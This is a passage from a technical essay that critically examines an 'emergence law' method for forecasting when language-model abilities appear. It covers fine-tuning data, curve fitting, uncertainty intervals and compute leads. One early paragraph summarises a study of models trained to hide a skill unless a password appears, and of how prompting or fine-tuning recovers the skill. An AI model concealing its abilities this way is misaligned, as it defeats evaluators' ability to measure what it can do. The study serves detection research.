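Snell and colleagues' check with a continuous score doesn't settle the matter, because the log-probability of the correct answer also stays flat if the model can identify the right option but can't map it to a letter. A cleaner test would be to fine-tune the checkpoints on multiple-choice questions about simple facts that every checkpoint has already learned. Any movement of the MMLU elbow would then come from the format alone. Existing experiments with multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks come close, but those questions also exercise knowledge and reasoning.

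### What each explanation implies for the forecast

If fine-tuning brings out a latent skill, a forecaster has good reason to expect the skill in future models. Pretraining has already built it in a weak model, and a stronger one should need less help to use it. But a prompt may not be enough help. *The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 study, tested this with models that researchers had trained to hide a skill unless the input contained a password. On multiple-choice questions, prompting could bring the skill out without the password. On a programming task, only fine-tuning worked for the models that the researchers had made hardest to unlock. OpenLLaMA's developers did not train it to hide anything, so prompting could fail in the same way but would not be expected to. Still, the prefix-tuning result suggests that the weaker checkpoints may have skill at MMLU that a prompt can't bring out.

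If fine-tuning teaches a new skill, the forecast depends on whether more pretraining would teach it too. This is plausible for school mathematics, which is common in web text, but much less so for the rules of a company's private programming language. A thousand examples could teach a small model these rules, and the elbow would move just as it does on GSM8K. But a larger model's public training text would not contain the rules. If a handful of examples in its prompt were not enough to work them out, the forecast would predict an ability that the larger model does not gain.

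If fine-tuning mainly teaches the model the test's format, the forecast predicts when larger models will pass the test, not when they will gain the knowledge it is meant to measure. Today's models might already show that knowledge if the question were asked differently.

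## The emergence law and how it is fitted

A forecaster can use the elbow's movement without knowing its cause if the movement follows a regular curve. Snell and colleagues call this curve an emergence law. It gives the point of emergence E for any number D of fine-tuning examples.

### The procedure

1. Choose several checkpoints from one training run of a small model, all of them pre-emergence on the task. Snell and colleagues used six to nine per task.
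2. Draw random subsets of the task's training data. They began with a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on, then added sizes close to the smallest at which any checkpoint still rose above the floor. They drew two samples of each size, because the luck of the draw affects the scores.
3. Fine-tune every checkpoint separately on every subset and on the full training set, and score each resulting model. On MMLU, with six checkpoints and six subset sizes, this came to 78 fine-tuned models.
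4. Score the original checkpoints with the few-shot prompt. This step is optional.
5. Fit a single formula, which contains the emergence law, to all the scores at once.
6. Read the emergence law at the low-data limit D0, normally the number of solved examples in the prompt. This value of E is the forecast.
7. Estimate the uncertainty by finding out which other values of E would also be consistent with the scores.

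The forecast is the pretraining loss at which larger models will gain the ability. To convert that loss into a parameter count or an amount of compute, the forecaster needs a separate curve showing how loss falls as models grow.

### A curve for the elbow

The emergence law has three parameters:

E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

C is the point of emergence at D = 1, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. The other term is the emergence shift, which is how far fine-tuning has moved the elbow toward weaker models. The coefficient k scales this shift, and the exponent α controls how it grows with data. If α is 1, each tenfold increase in data moves the elbow by the same distance, and if α is larger, each tenfold increase moves it further than the one before. Changing the base of the logarithm only rescales k. Snell and colleagues chose this formula because it described their results well, and did not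 derive it from a theory of fine-tuning.

As an example with invented parameters, let k = 0.0001, α = 4 and C = 1.80, with natural logarithms. For D = 5 examples, log D is about 1.61 and its fourth power is about 6.7, so E is 1.80 + 0.0007, or about 1.801 nats. The same calculation gives 1.823 nats at 50 examples, 1.949 at 500, 2.134 at 2,000 and 2.452 at 8,000.

The forecast for a prompt with five examples is therefore almost equal to C, the loss that the elbow approaches as the fine-tuning data shrinks to almost nothing. The shift at five examples is less than half a percent of the shift at 500, so the exact number of examples in the prompt changes the forecast only slightly.

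### Why the elbow has to be inferred

No experiment measures E directly. Each fine-tuning run yields one score, for one checkpoint and one amount of data. The elbow is the loss at which a line through the scores of several checkpoints meets the floor, so it only appears when the forecaster looks at many runs together. One could fit a separate hinge for each amount of data and then draw a curve through the elbows. Snell and colleagues instead put the emergence law inside the hinge function and fit everything at once:

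Perf = A · max(E(D) − L, 0) + B + Δ · [fine-tuned]

A, B and L mean the same as in the simple hinge, except that B is now the floor for prompted models only. The bracket equals 1 for a fine-tuned model and 0 for a prompted one, so Δ is the amount by which fine-tuning raises the floor. For prompted models, D is set to D0. The forecaster has to find six numbers: A, B, Δ, k, α and C.

To continue the invented example, let the slope A be 50 percentage points per nat, the floor B 25 percent and Δ 2 points. The formula then gives these scores for two checkpoints:

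| Examples | E(D) in nats | Score at a loss of 2.10 | Score at a loss of 1.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, in a prompt | 1.801 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 50 | 1.823 | 27.0% | 27.0% |
| 500 | 1.949 | 27.0% | 29.5% |
| 2,000 | 2.134 | 28.7% | 38.7% |
| 8,000 | 2.452 | 44.6% | 54.6% |

With 500 examples, only the checkpoint at 1.90 has risen, and a single raised score can't determine both a slope and an elbow. But the joint formula uses the same slope for every amount of data, so the slope can be estimated from the runs with 2,000 and 8,000 examples. At 50 points per nat, a rise of 2.5 points puts the elbow about 0.05 nats above 1.90, at 1.95. Sharing the slope matters because the smallest subsets are closest to the few-shot case, but few of their checkpoints have risen. With 50 examples, neither checkpoint has risen, so we can conclude only that the elbow is no higher than 1.90.

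The formula makes two strong assumptions. It gives every line the same slope, whether the model was given five examples in a prompt or trained on thousands, and it raises the floor by the same Δ for a few hundred training examples as for the full training set. If small amounts of data actually produced a gentler slope, the shared slope would be too steep for them. The fit would then account for their low scores by placing the elbow too close to the checkpoint's loss, which could shift the forecast.

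### Finding the best fit

The best fit is the set of six numbers that makes the formula's predictions closest to the measured scores. Snell and colleagues square the difference between each score and its prediction, divide by the number of fine-tuning examples, and look for the smallest total:

Σᵢ (scoreᵢ − Perfᵢ)² / Dᵢ

Because of the division, a run with 500 examples counts sixteen times as much as a run with 8,000. The invented example shows why small subsets should get extra weight. Suppose the forecaster knew the elbow only at 500 and 8,000 examples. Curves with α = 3, 4 and 5 can all pass through these two points if k and C are adjusted to match. At 2,000 examples the three curves give 2.155, 2.134 and 2.113 nats, which noisy scores could hardly separate. At five examples they give 1.705, 1.801 and 1.855, so the differences between them are several times larger. Results from smaller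 subsets shorten the distance over which the curves can spread apart.

The search for the minimum has two stages. First, a program tries every combination from a coarse grid of values for A, B, k, α and C, about 3.8 million combinations, and keeps the 100,000 with the smallest error. It then improves each of these with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method that repeatedly adjusts all the parameters to reduce the error. The final fit is the result with the smallest error.

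The fit uses many starting points because part of the hinge is flat. If a starting guess places the elbow below the loss of every checkpoint, the formula predicts flat scores everywhere. Small changes to k, α or C then leave the error unchanged, so L-BFGS has no gradient to follow. The grid is too coarse to use alone. Its values of C are half a nat apart, while Snell and colleagues count a forecast as failed if it misses by more than 0.1 nats. The invented k of 0.0001 would fall between the grid's first two values for k, 0 and 0.05.

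### Testing the parts of the formula

To see which choices matter, Snell and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time and forecast all four tasks again. One alternative was an ordinary power law in D, with no logarithm:

E(D) = k · D^α + C

This generally gave worse forecasts, and the invented example suggests why. An ordinary power law with k = 0.022, α = 0.39 and C = 1.695 passes through the same elbows at 500, 2,000 and 8,000 examples, but the two curves separate below that range. From 50 examples down to one, the original curve falls by only 0.023 nats, while the power law falls by about 0.08. At five examples, the power law gives 1.736 nats and the original gives 1.801. This difference alone is almost two thirds of the permitted error of 0.1 nats.

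The logarithmic form is correct in the example because we built the example with it. On real tasks, both forms may fit the fine-tuned scores about equally well, and the argument for the logarithm is that it predicted the few-shot elbow better. Snell and colleagues compared the two forms on the same four tasks they used to report the method's accuracy, so some of that accuracy may come from a formula that happens to suit those tasks.

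They also varied the low-data limit, D0. For a prompt with N examples, they tried values of 1, N, 2N and 10N. N generally worked best, but they found that the choice has little effect within what they considered a reasonable range, below 10N. With the invented parameters and a prompt of five examples, the four settings give 1.800, 1.801, 1.803 and 1.823 nats. The curve is so flat at this end that a tenfold error in D0 changes the forecast by only 0.02 nats. The choice would matter more with a steeper curve, like the ordinary power law.

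The smallest usable value of D is 1. The logarithm is undefined at D = 0, so the law cannot be applied to a prompt without solved examples. This matters little on MMLU, where the elbow was about the same with no examples as with five.

Snell and colleagues introduced Δ so that they could include the few-shot scores, but removing it made forecasts only marginally worse. This is unsurprising, because flat few-shot scores only help to separate B from Δ and set an upper bound on E. Fine-tuned scores alone determine only the sum of B and Δ, but they may already point to an elbow below that upper bound, as they do in the example. The bound then adds almost nothing.

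### How uncertain the fit is

Many combinations of the six parameters fit noisy scores nearly as well as the best one, and they can give quite different forecasts. Snell and colleagues explored these combinations by posterior sampling, in which a program moves through possible parameter values at random and visits better-fitting combinations more often. They started with a uniform prior, which favours no values in advance. Four separate runs, or chains, produced 100,000 combinations after a warm-up period. Each combination gives a value of E at D0, and the middle 90 percent of these values is the reported interval.

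How strongly the program prefers good fits depends on a number called the temperature, T. It visits each combination with a probability proportional to

exp(−error / T)

The higher the temperature, the further the sampler moves from the best fit. Snell and colleagues found that the sampler was extremely unstable when the temperature wasn't tuned, with parameter values far outside any plausible range. They tried seven temperatures, from 10⁻³ down to 10⁻⁹ in factors of ten, and kept the highest at which the sampled distribution peaked around the best fit.

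This makes the width of the intervals hard to interpret. In a standard statistical analysis, the temperature follows from the noise in the data, and noisier scores lead to a wider interval. Here the researchers chose the temperature at which the sampler worked properly. Near the best fit, the spread of the samples grows roughly with the square root of T, so the next lower temperature on their list would have made the intervals about a third as wide. Dividing by D creates a similar problem because, as a statement about noise, it implies that scores become less reliable as the training set grows, and there is no reason to believe that. The division is a sensible way to emphasise small subsets but a poor basis for calculating probabilities.

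Snell and colleagues describe the intervals as calibrated, which would mean that 90 percent of such intervals contain the true value. Nothing in the procedure guarantees this, and on MMLU and CoLA the true point of emergence fell outside the interval. On GSM8K even the best fit, at 2.006 nats, lies just above its own interval, which runs from 1.813 to 2.003. The sampled distribution has a long tail toward lower losses, probably because flat few-shot scores are evidence against early emergence but are consistent with almost any later point, so the sampler finds many more combinations at lower losses.

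As a check, Snell and colleagues also estimated the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which needs no temperature. They drew 1,000 new datasets at random from their own results, allowing repeats and giving results from small subsets a higher chance of selection. They then fitted the emergence law to each dataset and looked at the spread of the forecasts. They found the bootstrap intervals fairly similar to those from sampling, and on MMLU the two nearly coincide. But on GSM8K the bootstrap interval runs from 1.978 to 2.036, less than a third of the width of the sampling interval, and on CommonsenseQA it is more than twice as wide as the sampling interval. Given these disagreements, the intervals are useful only as a rough indication of scale.

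Neither method covers every source of error. Both assume the formula is correct, so they leave out the difference between the logarithmic curve and the ordinary power law. Both also use checkpoints from a single pretraining run, so they miss any chance variation between runs.

The direct way to test a predicted range is to fix it before collecting new cases. Howe did this in his study of how small models acquire a copying skill. He predicted that the skill would appear at between 1.11 and 1.36 times the training step at which the known component formed, registered that range, and then trained new models at a learning rate he had not used before. All five new cases fell within the range. This is weak evidence, because a range that contains only 55 percent of cases would contain all five about one time in twenty. No comparable test on new training runs exists for emergence laws.

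### Treating a prompt as a small training set

Evaluating the law at D0 = N assumes that putting N solved examples in a prompt is equivalent to fine-tuning on N examples, although only fine-tuning changes the model's parameters.

Some theory connects giving a model examples in a prompt with fine-tuning it. *Context Collapse* (2026) reviews work in which transformers, the type of network behind most language models, learned to solve regression problems from examples in their input. Their calculations approximated gradient descent, the method fine-tuning uses to adjust parameters. In simplified models, each layer can carry out one step of gradient descent. But the researchers had trained these networks specifically on regression problems, and *Learning without training* (2025) notes that some of the results concern linear transformers, a simplified version of the real architecture. It also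 cites an opposing view, that examples in a prompt only help a language model retrieve abilities it learned in pretraining. If so, prompting resembles fine-tuning only to the extent that fine-tuning also brings out abilities the model already has.

In experiments, prompting with examples and fine-tuning on them gave similar average accuracy but differed widely in detail. Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, gave a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters 16 examples of a simple task, either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data. The six tasks included naming a country's capital and doubling a number. Without examples, the model got at most 3 percent right. Its average accuracy was 89.3 percent with the examples in the prompt and between 86.5 and 88.2 percent with four kinds of fine-tuning. However,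 prompting was about nine points better on capitals, and fine-tuning was more than 18 points better on doubling. When Skianis and Likas reworded the questions, the prompted model stayed at 89 percent, while one of the fine-tuned versions dropped to 48 percent. The experiment covers only tasks that the model could already do well from a prompt, which excludes the case that matters for forecasting, since a pre-emergence model by definition can't do the task that way.

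There is also no reason to expect one solved example in a prompt to be worth exactly one fine-tuning example. *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?* (2025) notes that prompting often works better than fine-tuning on the same information, and attempts to train models for which the two have similar effects. In *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, Le Scao and Rush (2021) measured the value of a different kind of prompt. They fine-tuned a 355-million-parameter model once with each question embedded in a written pattern that hints at the task, and once with a newly added classifier and no pattern. With the pattern, the model needed about 280 fewer training examples on one test of logical inference and about 3,500 fewer on another, but about 420 more on Word in Context. These patterns contained no solved examples, so the figures don't apply directly to prompts with solved examples. They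 do show that a prompt can be worth hundreds of training examples and that its value varies greatly between tasks.

The flat end of the emergence law partly protects against this. With the invented parameters, a five-example prompt would have to be worth about 280 fine-tuning examples before the forecast was off by 0.1 nats. The forecast would suffer little if each prompt example were worth five or ten fine-tuning examples, but it could be spoiled if each were worth fifty or more.

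The support for treating a prompt as a small training set is empirical. On the four OpenLLaMA tasks, the curve extended down to N examples came within 0.1 nats of the true few-shot elbow. This shows that as fine-tuning data becomes scarce, the elbow moves back to about where it is with prompting. It is little evidence on whether five prompted examples equal five training examples, because the forecast is nearly the same for one example as for ten. Longer prompts would allow a more demanding test. If the equivalence holds, a prompt with 500 solved examples should move the elbow about as far as fine-tuning on 500 does, which in the invented example is from 1.80 to 1.95 nats.

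## How accurate the forecasts were and how far ahead they reached

Few-shot scores on all four OpenLLaMA tasks start to rise within the range of the three model sizes, so Snell and colleagues could compare each forecast with the actual elbow, the point where the rise begins. They fitted the emergence law only to checkpoints of the smallest model, which has 3 billion parameters. They took the few-shot elbow for all three sizes together as the truth and counted a forecast as successful if its best fit came within 0.1 nats of that elbow.

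All four forecasts passed:

| Task | Forecast (nats) | True elbow (nats) | Error (nats) | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 2.006 | 1.984 | 0.022 | Too early |
| MMLU | 1.855 | 1.814 | 0.041 | Too early |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.830 | 1.827 | 0.003 | Too early |
| CoLA | 1.769 | 1.833 | 0.064 | Too late |

A forecast is too early if it places the elbow at a higher loss than the true one, because it then predicts that a weaker model will gain the ability. The average error is 0.033 nats.

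Three of the eight checkpoints used for the GSM8K forecast had already passed the true elbow, so the forecast did not come entirely from pre-emergence models. But those three scored below 3 percent, about what a model gets by always giving the most common answer, so a forecaster with no larger models for comparison would have mistaken them for pre-emergence models.

### What an error of 0.1 nats means

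Snell and colleagues needed tasks on which the 3-billion-parameter model stays near chance and the two larger models do not. This restricts the elbows to a narrow range, and the four true values are at most 0.17 nats apart. A forecaster who skipped the fine-tuning and answered 1.90 nats for every task would also have succeeded on all four.

Nobody could have known to answer 1.90, but a forecaster who always predicted that an ability would appear just beyond the best model available might have come close. Under this rule, the forecast for every task is the final loss of the 3-billion-parameter model. That loss must lie between about 1.83 and 1.98 nats, because the model finished training short of the elbow on three tasks and past it on GSM8K. If it lies near the middle of this range, the rule passes on all four tasks, and at worst it misses by 0.17 nats. Snell and colleagues report no such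 baseline, so the four successes are weak evidence that the emergence law forecasts better than the simple rule.

The size of the errors is better evidence. Predicting 1.90 nats every time gives an average error of 0.078 nats, more than twice that of the emergence law. The law also correctly predicted that the ability would appear first on GSM8K. It put the other three tasks in reverse order, but their elbows are within 0.02 nats of each other, so their order is a weak test of the law.

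The tolerance is also large enough that a forecast can pass even if its error is about as large as the gap between the strongest model it uses and the model it is meant to predict. Meta's 13- and 34-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 models, which were trained on the same amount of text, differ by 0.1 nats in loss and by a factor of 2.6 in training compute. Losses from different model families are not strictly comparable, but at this rate the CoLA error of 0.064 nats corresponds to a factor of about 1.8 in compute. The first model to show the ability on CoLA used only about twice the training compute of the finished 3-billion-parameter model, the strongest one used in the forecast.

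### How often the intervals contained the truth

The true elbow fell inside both 90 percent intervals on two of the four tasks:

| Task | True elbow | Interval from sampling | Interval from bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.984 | 1.813 to 2.003 | 1.978 to 2.036 |
| MMLU | 1.814 | 1.825 to 1.869 | 1.818 to 1.871 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.827 | 1.781 to 1.843 | 1.723 to 1.863 |
| CoLA | 1.833 | 1.712 to 1.804 | 1.738 to 1.798 |

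The true elbow lies below both intervals on MMLU, so the ability appeared later than forecast, and above both on CoLA, so it appeared earlier. Because the errors go in opposite directions, moving all the intervals up or down would not correct both, and the intervals would have to be wider.

If each interval had a 90 percent chance of containing the true value, and the tasks were independent, two or more misses in four would happen about one time in twenty. Four tasks are too few to settle whether the intervals are calibrated, but the results don't support saying they are. The MMLU miss may not mean much, because the true elbow is only 0.004 nats outside the bootstrap interval and is itself estimated from noisy scores. Snell and colleagues report it without an interval. The CoLA miss is about 0.03 nats under both methods and is harder to dismiss.

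### Forecasting from weaker checkpoints

To find out how far ahead the method can see, Snell and colleagues withheld the last and strongest checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model, one after another, and repeated the forecast each time. They measured the distance as a compute lead, the training compute of the earliest model past the true elbow divided by that of the strongest checkpoint used in the forecast. Errors are in nats, and those above 0.1 are failures:

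| Last checkpoints withheld | MMLU | GSM8K | CoLA | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.041 | 0.022 | 0.064 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 0.043 | 0.069 | 0.026 | 0.985 |
| 2 | 0.076 | 0.087 | 0.165 | 0.102 |
| 3 | 0.664 | 0.110 | 2.217 | 0.616 |
| 4 | 2.308 | 0.044 | 1.039 | 0.581 |
| Reported compute lead | 4.3 | 3.9 | 2.3 | 1.9 |

The clearest result is on MMLU. When Snell and colleagues withheld two checkpoints, the strongest one left had been trained on 629 billion tokens, using about 10²² FLOP. The earliest model past the elbow used about 5·10²² FLOP, 4.3 times as much. The forecast worked at this distance and at both shorter ones, but failed badly when they withheld a third checkpoint.

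The GSM8K lead is much less secure. The forecast was off by 0.110 nats with three checkpoints withheld but succeeded with four. Snell and colleagues attribute the failure to noise, and the error was only just outside the 0.1-nat tolerance. But they calculate the lead from the earliest success, which favours the method because trying more distances raises the chance that some distant forecast falls within the tolerance by luck. Someone forecasting a real future model would not know which forecast was accurate only by luck.

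If a stricter rule stopped at the first failure, the GSM8K lead would start from the checkpoint at 629 billion tokens instead of the one at 210 billion, which had a third of the compute. That would reduce the lead from 3.9 to about 1.3 and leave the other three leads unchanged. The failure also weakens Snell and colleagues' answer to the objection that three GSM8K checkpoints were past the elbow. They point out that the method still works without those checkpoints. It works with four withheld, but it failed with only the last three withheld, and those are presumably the ones in question.

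CommonsenseQA has the smallest error in the table but the least stable forecasts. Withholding one of its nine checkpoints raised the error from 0.003 to 0.985 nats, and withholding a second lowered it to 0.102. The near-perfect forecast from all nine checkpoints was therefore partly luck.

Six of the 16 forecasts with checkpoints withheld succeeded. Some of the failures are large enough for a forecaster to notice. A miss of 2.217 nats on CoLA puts the predicted elbow either below zero, which is impossible for a loss, or above 4 nats, where models are far too weak to show the ability. The miss of 0.985 nats on CommonsenseQA is more dangerous. It probably puts the predicted elbow near 0.84 nats, because an error in the other direction would contradict the flat few-shot scores. A forecaster would then conclude that the ability was far off, when a model with a little over twice the compute of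 the best remaining checkpoint already had it.

The intervals were little help in spotting these failures. In nine of the ten failed forecasts, about 95 percent of the sampled values were wrong by roughly 0.1 nats or more. With two checkpoints removed for CommonsenseQA, for example, the middle 90 percent of the sampled errors ran from 0.098 to 0.104 nats, so the forecast looked precise even though it was wrong. Only the failed GSM8K forecast had a range that included small errors.

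Withholding checkpoints lengthens the forecast but also leaves fewer points to fit, which may have contributed to the failures. MMLU started with six checkpoints, so withholding four left two, and Snell and colleagues think a hinge needs at least three. A run with more closely spaced early checkpoints might allow forecasts from further ahead. Snell and colleagues also tried thinning out the checkpoints and removing some fine-tuning subsets, and some of those changes caused large misses too.

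### A ratio of compute, not of time

Berti and colleagues write in their survey that the method anticipates emergent abilities "up to four times earlier than traditional methods". They misread the result. The factor of four is a ratio between the training compute of two models, not a measure of time. Snell and colleagues also didn't compare their method with a traditional one, because they knew of none that could forecast from pre-emergence models. Elsewhere in the same passage, Berti and colleagues correctly note that forecasts reach only across a fourfold range of scale.

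The warning time from a compute lead depends on how fast developers scale up. If the compute used in the largest training runs grew fourfold each year, a 4.3-fold lead would give about a year of warning, and a 1.9-fold lead would give between five and six months. Fine-tuning dozens of models to make the forecast would take up part of that time.

### Known answers and no negative cases

Snell and colleagues also used these four tasks to compare versions of their method, so their reported errors may be smaller than those on a new task. The closest thing to an independent test is their forecast for a second OpenLLaMA series, which its developers trained on a different mixture of text. The forecast missed the MMLU elbow by only 0.007 nats, though MMLU was not a new task.

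Howe, whose method forecasts when small models acquire a copying skill, argues that forecasts should be scored on warning time as well as accuracy, and compared with simpler rules. In his own tests, a rule triggered when the training loss fell to a certain level ranked his 30 runs as accurately as his method did. But it typically gave only 50 training steps of notice, compared with 975 for his method, so it was detecting the change as it happened. Snell and colleagues report warning time, as compute leads, but they don't include a simple baseline, which would have shown how much of their accuracy came from fine-tuning.

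Howe also argues for testing negative cases, in which the ability never arrives. He trained models that could not learn the copying skill, some because their training text contained no repetition to copy. In a simple artificial language, his warning sign appeared in none of ten such runs. He then designed a second language in which the same internal component was useful for something else, and the sign gave a false alarm in all ten runs. He had to combine it with a second sign to eliminate the false alarms.

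The four OpenLLaMA tasks can't reveal false alarms of this kind, because Snell and colleagues chose tasks on which the ability does emerge. Researchers could test for false alarms with a task that small models can learn from fine-tuning but that the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models still fail when prompted. The emergence law would give a false alarm if it predicted emergence within that size range. Without such tests, the results show only how well the method predicts when an ability will emerge if it is coming soon.

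### Longer forecasts for scores that already rise

Forecasts can reach much further once scores have begun to rise. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast of GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, from models trained with no more than a thousandth of its compute. The pass rate is the probability that a model's program passes the tests for a problem. OpenAI averaged its logarithm over a group of problems and fitted a power law in training compute C:

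−mean(log pass rate) = α · C^(−k)

OpenAI registered the forecasts before GPT-4 had finished training. They were very accurate for the group of problems shown in OpenAI's report and almost as accurate for most other groups, though GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest group.

Snell and colleagues acknowledge that their fourfold lead falls far short of OpenAI's. But OpenAI had an easier forecasting task. It used only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once in a large number of attempts, and it left out the 15 hardest. The small models' scores therefore had a trend that could be extended, unlike scores from before an ability emerges. OpenAI also wrote that certain abilities remained hard to predict.

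A thousandfold reach may be unusual even for rising scores. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) used a similar power law to forecast the GSM8K result of the largest Pythia model, which has 12 billion parameters, from checkpoints trained with progressively less compute. The forecasts were reliable only if the best checkpoint in the fit had at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. A hundredfold reach is still more than twenty times the best lead from an emergence law.

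The Pythia result also shows that some scores are flat only because the measurement is too coarse. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that all the Pythia models scored at chance on GSM8K without fine-tuning, but repeated sampling produced pass rates with a usable trend. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) extended this with a procedure called PassUntil. The model keeps answering a question until one or two answers are correct, or until it reaches a limit such as 100,000 attempts. Dividing the number of correct answers by the number of attempts gives an estimate of the model's success rate, and this can detect rates as low as about one in 100,000.

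With this measure, Hu and colleagues forecast the HumanEval score of a 2.4-billion-parameter model before training it, with a reported deviation of 0.05 percent. They fit the forecast to smaller models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They trained each model on text in proportion to its size, so the target used only about 2.6 times as much compute as the largest smaller model, which is the lead as Snell and colleagues measure it.

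PassUntil would be a natural alternative to the emergence law on GSM8K, where a blind guess almost never produces the right number, but nobody has compared the two on the same checkpoints. Hu and colleagues designed PassUntil only for tasks on which guessing scores zero, which excludes MMLU and CommonsenseQA. On a four-option question, more attempts only give a more precise estimate of the 25 percent score from guessing. Fine-tuning can still raise a pre-emergence model's score above chance, so its advantage over PassUntil is clearer on multiple-choice tests than on open-answer tasks.

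## How the forecast depends on the amount of fine-tuning data

Repeated sampling with PassUntil requires only test questions, but fitting an emergence law also requires training examples with correct answers. Snell and colleagues had thousands of examples for each of their four tasks. For a new task, a forecaster may have only a few hundred, and so needs to know how many examples a forecast requires and how to divide them into subsets.

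### Why the smallest useful subsets matter most

Fine-tuning on smaller subsets of the data means the forecast has to extrapolate less far to reach a five-example prompt, but if the subset is too small, no checkpoint scores above the floor. Snell and colleagues found that the smallest useful subsets often had a few hundred examples.

This minimum size depends on how far the checkpoints are from the few-shot elbow. A checkpoint with loss L starts to rise when E(D) reaches L, so solving the emergence law for D gives the least data that lifts it:

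D_min = exp( ((L − C) / k)^(1/α) )

In the earlier invented example, with k = 0.0001, α = 4 and C = 1.80, a checkpoint at 1.90 nats needs about 280 examples, one at 2.10 about 1,600, and one at 2.30 about 4,500. Forecasting from weaker models therefore takes more data. It also requires a longer extrapolation, because fine-tuning on small subsets no longer has a visible effect.

Too much data can also be unhelpful. On CoLA, the full training set gives a rising line with no corner. Snell and colleagues went down to 1/128 of the training set, or about 70 sentences, to find the corner.

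### Two curves through the same elbows

The invented curve is not the only one that fits its elbows at 500 and 8,000 examples. An emergence law with α = 2, k = 0.01194 and C = 1.488 also passes through both points, and its forecast is further off than those of the earlier alternatives with α = 3 and α = 5:

| Examples | Elbow with α = 4 (nats) | Elbow with α = 2 (nats) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
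| 5 | 1.801 | 1.519 | 0.282 |
| 50 | 1.823 | 1.671 | 0.152 |
| 200 | 1.879 | 1.823 | 0.056 |
| 500 | 1.949 | 1.949 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 2.134 | 2.178 | 0.044 |
| 8,000 | 2.452 | 2.452 | 0 |

The two forecasts for a five-example prompt, 1.80 and 1.52 nats, differ by almost three times the permitted error. Large subsets alone aren't enough to determine which is right.

A subset of 2,000 examples would help a little. With a slope of 50 percentage points per nat, the difference of 0.044 nats changes a checkpoint's score by 2.2 points. But on a test with 1,500 questions, about the size of MMLU's validation set, a score near 40 percent has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The score from one run could easily fall closer to the wrong curve, even before accounting for random variation in the choice of training examples.

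### Leaving out small or large subsets

Snell and colleagues tested this on the real tasks by removing the smallest or largest subset sizes and fitting the law again. The table gives the error of each forecast in nats. As before, errors above 0.1 count as failures:

| Subset sizes removed | GSM8K | MMLU | CommonsenseQA | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 0.014 | 0.022 | 0.051 | 0.071 |
| Two smallest | 0.047 | 0.025 | 0.087 | 0.634 |
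| Three smallest | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.988 | 1.513 |
| Largest | 0.022 | 0.034 | 0.045 | 0.036 |
| Two largest | 0.005 | 1.017 | 0.057 | 0.004 |
| Three largest | 0.016 | 0.332 | 0.089 | 0.044 |

CoLA and CommonsenseQA behave as the invented example suggests. Without the three smallest subsets, the CommonsenseQA forecast misses by almost one nat, even though the smallest remaining subset has more than 800 examples. The CoLA forecast fails once the two smallest subsets are removed. Removing the largest CoLA subsets does very little harm, presumably because they provide little information about where the corner is.

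MMLU shows the opposite pattern. Its forecast was most accurate without the three smallest subsets, which left only subsets of more than 2,000 questions, and it failed without the two largest. This is probably because fine-tuning on the large subsets raises the scores of the most checkpoints, so these subsets determine the slope. MMLU had only six checkpoints, and if few of their scores rise, many combinations of slope and elbow fit the scores.

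Snell and colleagues conclude that the smaller subsets matter more than the larger ones, but a forecaster needs both. Although the argument from extrapolation is sound, the results support it only weakly. Three of twelve forecasts failed after small subsets were removed, compared with two of twelve after large ones were removed.

### The luck of the draw

When Snell and colleagues fitted the law to only the first of their two random samples of each size, the forecast passed on GSM8K but missed by 1.557 nats on CommonsenseQA, 0.244 on MMLU and 0.179 on CoLA. When they used only the second sample, with the same checkpoints and subset sizes, the forecast passed on all four tasks, and the error on CommonsenseQA was 0.035 nats. A forecaster who drew one sample per size to save money could have succeeded on one task or on all four, and would not have known which when making the forecast.

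Drawing more samples averages out this kind of luck, but not luck in the pretraining run, which all the checkpoints share. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* suggests how much that could matter. It examined ten Pythia models of each size that differed only in their random seed. At 160 and 410 million parameters, all ten learned a simple repetition task, but at smaller sizes some never did. To measure this variation for an emergence law, a forecaster would have to pretrain the small model several times, which takes far more compute than fine-tuning it.

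### Fewer or more widely spaced checkpoints

Using fewer checkpoints is another way to save runs. Here Snell and colleagues kept the later checkpoints, which are closest to the few-shot elbow, and dropped the early ones. They also tried taking every other checkpoint from the last six, which leaves three and can be done in two ways:

| Checkpoints used | GSM8K | MMLU | CommonsenseQA | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
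| Last 6 | 0.010 | 0.041 | 0.075 | 0.118 |
| Last 5 | 0.047 | 0.032 | 1.165 | 0.130 |
| Last 4 | 0.080 | 0.030 | 1.734 | 0.076 |
| Last 3 | 0.159 | 0.013 | 0.986 | 0.039 |
| Every other, first way | 0.019 | 0.070 | 1.663 | 0.033 |
| Every other, second way | 0.044 | 0.040 | 0.037 | 0.224 |

Six of eight forecasts succeeded when they used three checkpoints spread over a longer stretch of training, compared with two of four when they used the last three checkpoints. Spacing probably helps because the fit needs some checkpoints well past the fine-tuned elbow and some near it. It doesn't guarantee a good forecast, since both spaced sets failed on CommonsenseQA, one by 1.663 nats and the other by only 0.037.

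The forecast for GSM8K is the most stable in these tests, failing only with the last three checkpoints. This may be because three of the task's eight checkpoints had already passed the true elbow, which makes the forecast easier.

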